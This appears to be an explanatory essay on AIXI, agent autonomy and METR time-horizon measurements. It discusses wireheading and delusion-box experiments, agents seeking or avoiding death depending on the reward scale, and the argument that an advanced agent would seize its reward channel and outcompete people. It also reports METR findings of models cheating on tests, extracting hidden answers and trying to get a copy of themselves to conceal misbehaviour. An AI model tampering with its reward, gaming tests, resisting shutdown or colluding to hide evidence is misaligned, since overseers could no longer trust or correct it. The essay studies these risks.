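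AIXI works out every action from its history, without step-by-step instructions, a map of the environment or a list of subtasks from its designer. It also finds its own intermediate aims, such as climbing the slide in Legg and Hutter's playground example to get the reward of sliding down.

Such an aim lasts only as long as the agent expects it to bring reward, and AIXI doesn't choose what brings reward. The rewards come from outside, and Hutter's equation adds them up the same way in every cycle. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces rewards with a general utility function, but someone still has to write that function. NARS has a little more freedom, because it derives new tasks from the ones it receives and may keep working on them after dropping the originals.

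AIXI cannot represent a change to itself, because its hypotheses predict only the environment's responses. The Gödel machine can rewrite all its software, but it evaluates each rewrite with a utility function that its designer wrote. An agent that can change itself therefore cannot necessarily choose its own goals.

### Lovelace's objection

The oldest argument against autonomous machines dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

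Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines responds to the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything that followed from his own instructions. He thought the objection falsely assumed that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. He also pointed out that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what happened inside it.

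A designer may be unable to predict what even a very short program will do. Take a whole number, halve it if it is even, multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat until the result is 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Nobody has proved that every starting number leads to 1. The halting problem shows that this difficulty is general, because no algorithm can determine for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. With a program that learns, the designer also doesn't know what it will experience.

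But surprise is a low standard for autonomy, since a die surprises people too and nobody calls it autonomous. No program can work out all of AIXI's actions in advance, yet anyone who reads its equation knows what the actions are for. Part of Lovelace's objection therefore survives. She was wrong if she meant that designers must foresee what their machines do, but she was right about this agent's goal. Turing answered that too, by asking how anyone can be sure that their own original work did not grow from seeds their teachers planted.

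### Agents that fake their own inputs

A fixed goal can still lead an agent away from what its designer wanted. AIXI's goal is to maximise a reward signal, which its designer intends as a sign of something else, such as a clean floor. The device that produces the signal is part of the environment, so AIXI's hypotheses can describe it, and the agent can learn to interfere with it. The agent can do this without understanding or changing its own code.

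Ring and Orseau (2011) examined this by comparing four agents patterned on AIXI, each of which valued something different. They gave each agent a "delusion box", which let it replace its inputs with anything it liked. At first, the agents' code could not be modified.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward signal | gives itself the highest reward |
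| Goal-seeking | an input which indicates that it has reached its goal | shows itself that input |
| Prediction-seeking | predicting its next input correctly | shows itself something that never changes |
| Knowledge-seeking | inputs that rule out hypotheses | has no lasting use for the box |

Suppose a cleaning robot has 100 cycles left and earns an average reward of 0.6 per cycle by cleaning. If it keeps cleaning, it can expect a total of 60. If it instead spends five cycles rigging its sensor, earning nothing, and then receives 1 per cycle, it gets 95. The floor stays dirty, but this doesn't lower the robot's utility because, as *Delusion box* explains, a reinforcement-learning agent's utility depends only on its inputs.

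The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it gains no information from faking its own observations. If it doesn't know whether the next room is red or blue, looking rules out one colour, while painting a picture over its own lens rules out neither.

In a second stage, Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. With the box, the reinforcement-learning agent gets the highest reward in every cycle for as long as its code is intact, so it can only do better by keeping its code intact for longer. They conclude that under reasonable circumstances it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It no longer pursues whatever the designer meant the rewards to encourage. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved completely as expected, but this doesn't make it safe to use, since it might well damage a power station to find out what happens.

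In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard blames the problem on defining utility over inputs and recommends defining it over the agent's model of the world instead. The cleaning robot would then compare the floor its model predicts after rigging the sensor with the floor it predicts after cleaning, and it would choose to clean. This kind of self-deception is usually called "wireheading", a name that recalls 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Hibbard argues that he would refuse such stimulation because of what he cares about now, his health and his relations with other people.

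Hibbard accepts that his solution needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But even an accurate model is not enough for an agent like AIXI, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. A program can predict every camera image perfectly without containing any variable that a designer could identify as the floor.

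### An agent's attitude to its own death

An agent that can secure the highest reward for ever has a strong reason to stay alive. Other reward schemes give the opposite result. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a way to define death for an agent that cannot represent its own hardware. Some environment programs stop responding, so the probabilities of all possible next responses can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

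```
chance of death after an action = 1 − the sum of the probabilities of all possible next responses
```

If the only two possible responses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the remaining 0.1 is the chance of death. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state where every later reward is 0. Being dead therefore has a value of 0, and whether life is better depends on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale.

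Suppose a robot has ten cycles ahead of it and three options. It can stay at home and earn a reward of 0.4 per cycle. It can cross a road at the start, with a 10% chance of destruction, and earn 0.5 per cycle on the other side. Or it can switch itself off for good. The table shows the expected total reward for each option on the original scale, and after the designer adds 1 to every reward or subtracts 1 from every reward.

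| Option | Rewards from −1 to 0 | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | −6 | 4 | **14** |
| Cross the road | −4.5 | **4.5** | 13.5 |
| Switch itself off | **0** | 0 | 0 |

Each scale produces a different best choice. If all three lives had the same length, adding a constant to each reward would change every total equally and keep the order the same. But an agent that dies earlier receives the constant fewer times, so the totals change by different amounts.

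Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, the version of the ideal agent that knows its environment, seeks death when rewards lie between −1 and 0. AIXI would first have to learn which action kills it, and it cannot do so by trial and error. Its survival also biases its evidence. Suppose one hypothesis is that each cycle kills the agent with probability 1/2, and another is that nothing kills it. Ten cycles of survival reduce the weight of the first relative to the second by a factor of 1,024, and no observation the agent makes can increase that relative weight. Martin and colleagues show that the agent's belief in its own survival grows over time.

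Ideal agents would defend their existence only on some reward scales, and the designer picks the scale. This contradicts the common assumption that any intelligent agent would do so.

### Would an advanced agent take over its reward?

Ring and Orseau gave their agents the delusion box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for one.

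In one example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: its reward is the number on the display, or its reward is whatever number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is correct by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

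The test is worthwhile even if the agent considers the camera hypothesis improbable. If the agent averages a reward of 0.6 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left, it loses at most 0.6 by testing if the display determines the reward. If the camera determines the reward, the agent gains an extra 0.4 in each of the remaining 999 cycles, or about 400 in total. The expected gain therefore exceeds the expected loss if the probability of the camera hypothesis is above about 0.15%. The hypothesis is also true, because the designers connected the parts that way. No observation can refute the idea that the designers were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, since something sent every reward the agent has ever received.

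The argument relies on these assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does, so it thinks of the camera.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. The test costs little.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, some plan for controlling the reward will probably work.
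6. The agent can probably beat less capable opponents, including the people who want to stop it, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions give the agent a motive, and the last two let it succeed. Even then, it still has a use for more energy, because no guard around the camera is perfect and more energy can always make the reward slightly more secure. The agent values nothing else that would compete for that energy. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that, if its assumptions hold, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

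AIXI may not satisfy all of these assumptions. It explores too little in some computable worlds, so it might never hold up the card. It would also permanently violate the third assumption if it had a dogmatic prior on which touching the camera leads to "hell". These exceptions offer little reassurance, because a designer who wants a capable agent will try to remove such faults. The fifth assumption is easier to deny for simple systems. A chess program that can output only legal moves has no obvious way to reach anything that affects its reward, whereas an agent with internet access has many.

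Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the outcome and their concerns about each. A myopic agent cares only about rewards in the near future. An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that. A quantilizer picks at random among the better actions that a person might take. A risk-averse agent avoids plans that could go badly on some plausible hypothesis. An agent using inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour.

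*Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, an earlier paper from 2020, developed the first idea. It says that AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually hijacks its reward. The paper's alternative, BoMAI, works in episodes with a human operator in a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent maximises only the reward in the current episode, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase it. The drawback is that nobody can give such an agent a project whose results appear only after the door opens.

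### Trained systems need not want reward

In Hutter's equation, reward is the quantity that the agent maximises whenever it chooses an action. In most of today's systems, it has a different role. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this the basis of the best-known reply, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The methods he had in mind adjust a network's weights after each attempt at a task, roughly as follows:

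```
change in weights = small step × reward × the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely
```

The reward determines how strongly training reinforces what the network did, but the network may never receive the reward as an input. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its program passes some tests. If it never edits the tests during training, no update makes editing them more likely. AIXI, once it had a good model of the testing software, could work out that editing the tests would earn the reward, even if it had never tried it.

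Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to get pizza would qualify if it chose the reward signal without pizza over pizza without the signal. An agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward internally.

In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which reinforce actions without planning through a model of the environment. It therefore doesn't cover MC-AIXI, which plans for predicted reward at every step. For the systems it does cover, the mechanism shows that training need not produce a reward optimizer, but it is weaker support for the claim that training won't produce one. A network that had learned to consider what its scorer would reward might do very well in training, and the update would then reinforce that way of thinking as it would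 any other.

Both sides can cite evidence from recent models. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast program, instead copied the answer that the scoring software had already computed. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also saw the model reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

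This supports the first of Cohen and colleagues' assumptions, since the model clearly considered how its score came about, but it doesn't establish that the model wanted reward. METR's tests gave no training reward, so the cheating could be a habit that was rewarded in training. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. Turner argues on his website, TurnTrout, that such cheating is different from the phenomenon in his essay. A model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended solution to its task, whereas a reward optimizer would search for whatever input most activated its own reward system.

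A decisive experiment would have to give a model a way to get reward that had never produced reward in training. A model with only trained habits would have no particular tendency to use it, while one with AIXI's goal would use it as soon as it understood that it led to reward. Until such an experiment is run, the argument from the ideal agent applies to planners that aim at reward and remains a hypothesis about networks trained with reward.

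### Autonomy measured in hours

AIXI's independence has no limit within its lifetime, so it gives no scale for comparing systems that can work alone for a while. The most widely quoted scale for those systems is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time.

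METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each model six attempts at every task. Then it fits a curve of this form, where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b determines how steeply success falls:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)
```

With a horizon of 2 hours and b = 1, the model would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Real results are less regular. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

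METR says the horizon measures how difficult a task is, but people often mistake it for the time a system can act alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. Repetition does not lengthen a model's horizon, because a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a problem with the scale. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

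| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and METR also regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable on this set of tasks. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

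This dispute about cheating could not arise under the Legg–Hutter measure, which counts any reward the environment program gives, however the agent obtained it. AIXI would likewise count the reward from every successful exploit. METR can call an exploit cheating only because it distinguishes the task it intended from the score its software gives. Hutter's model includes the score but no separate intended task.

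METR's tasks also lack many of the difficulties that environments in Hutter's class can contain. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences from real work: software scores every task, none involves other agents, and very few penalise mistakes. An agent that would get caught in one of Hutter's traps could score well on tasks without traps. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because the same tasks reveal large differences between models, but the criticism of what the tasks leave out is fair.

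Human hours are an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for the systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

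METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

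Models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When they designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Deciding what is worth testing is closer to choosing a goal than fixing a program is, although METR still assigned the job.

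Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A success rate of 46% on the shorter tasks suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, well below the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam treats gaps like this as a refutation of METR's time-horizon chart, which he argues badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

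METR had warned of such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained, so it compares a model with a new employee or a freelancer, whereas most of a researcher's work depends on knowing the project. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, but they also show that success rates at least doubled in seven months. The rates vary widely with the kind of work: agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single number of hours doesn't show that variation, much as a single Legg–Hutter score doesn't show which environments an agent can handle.
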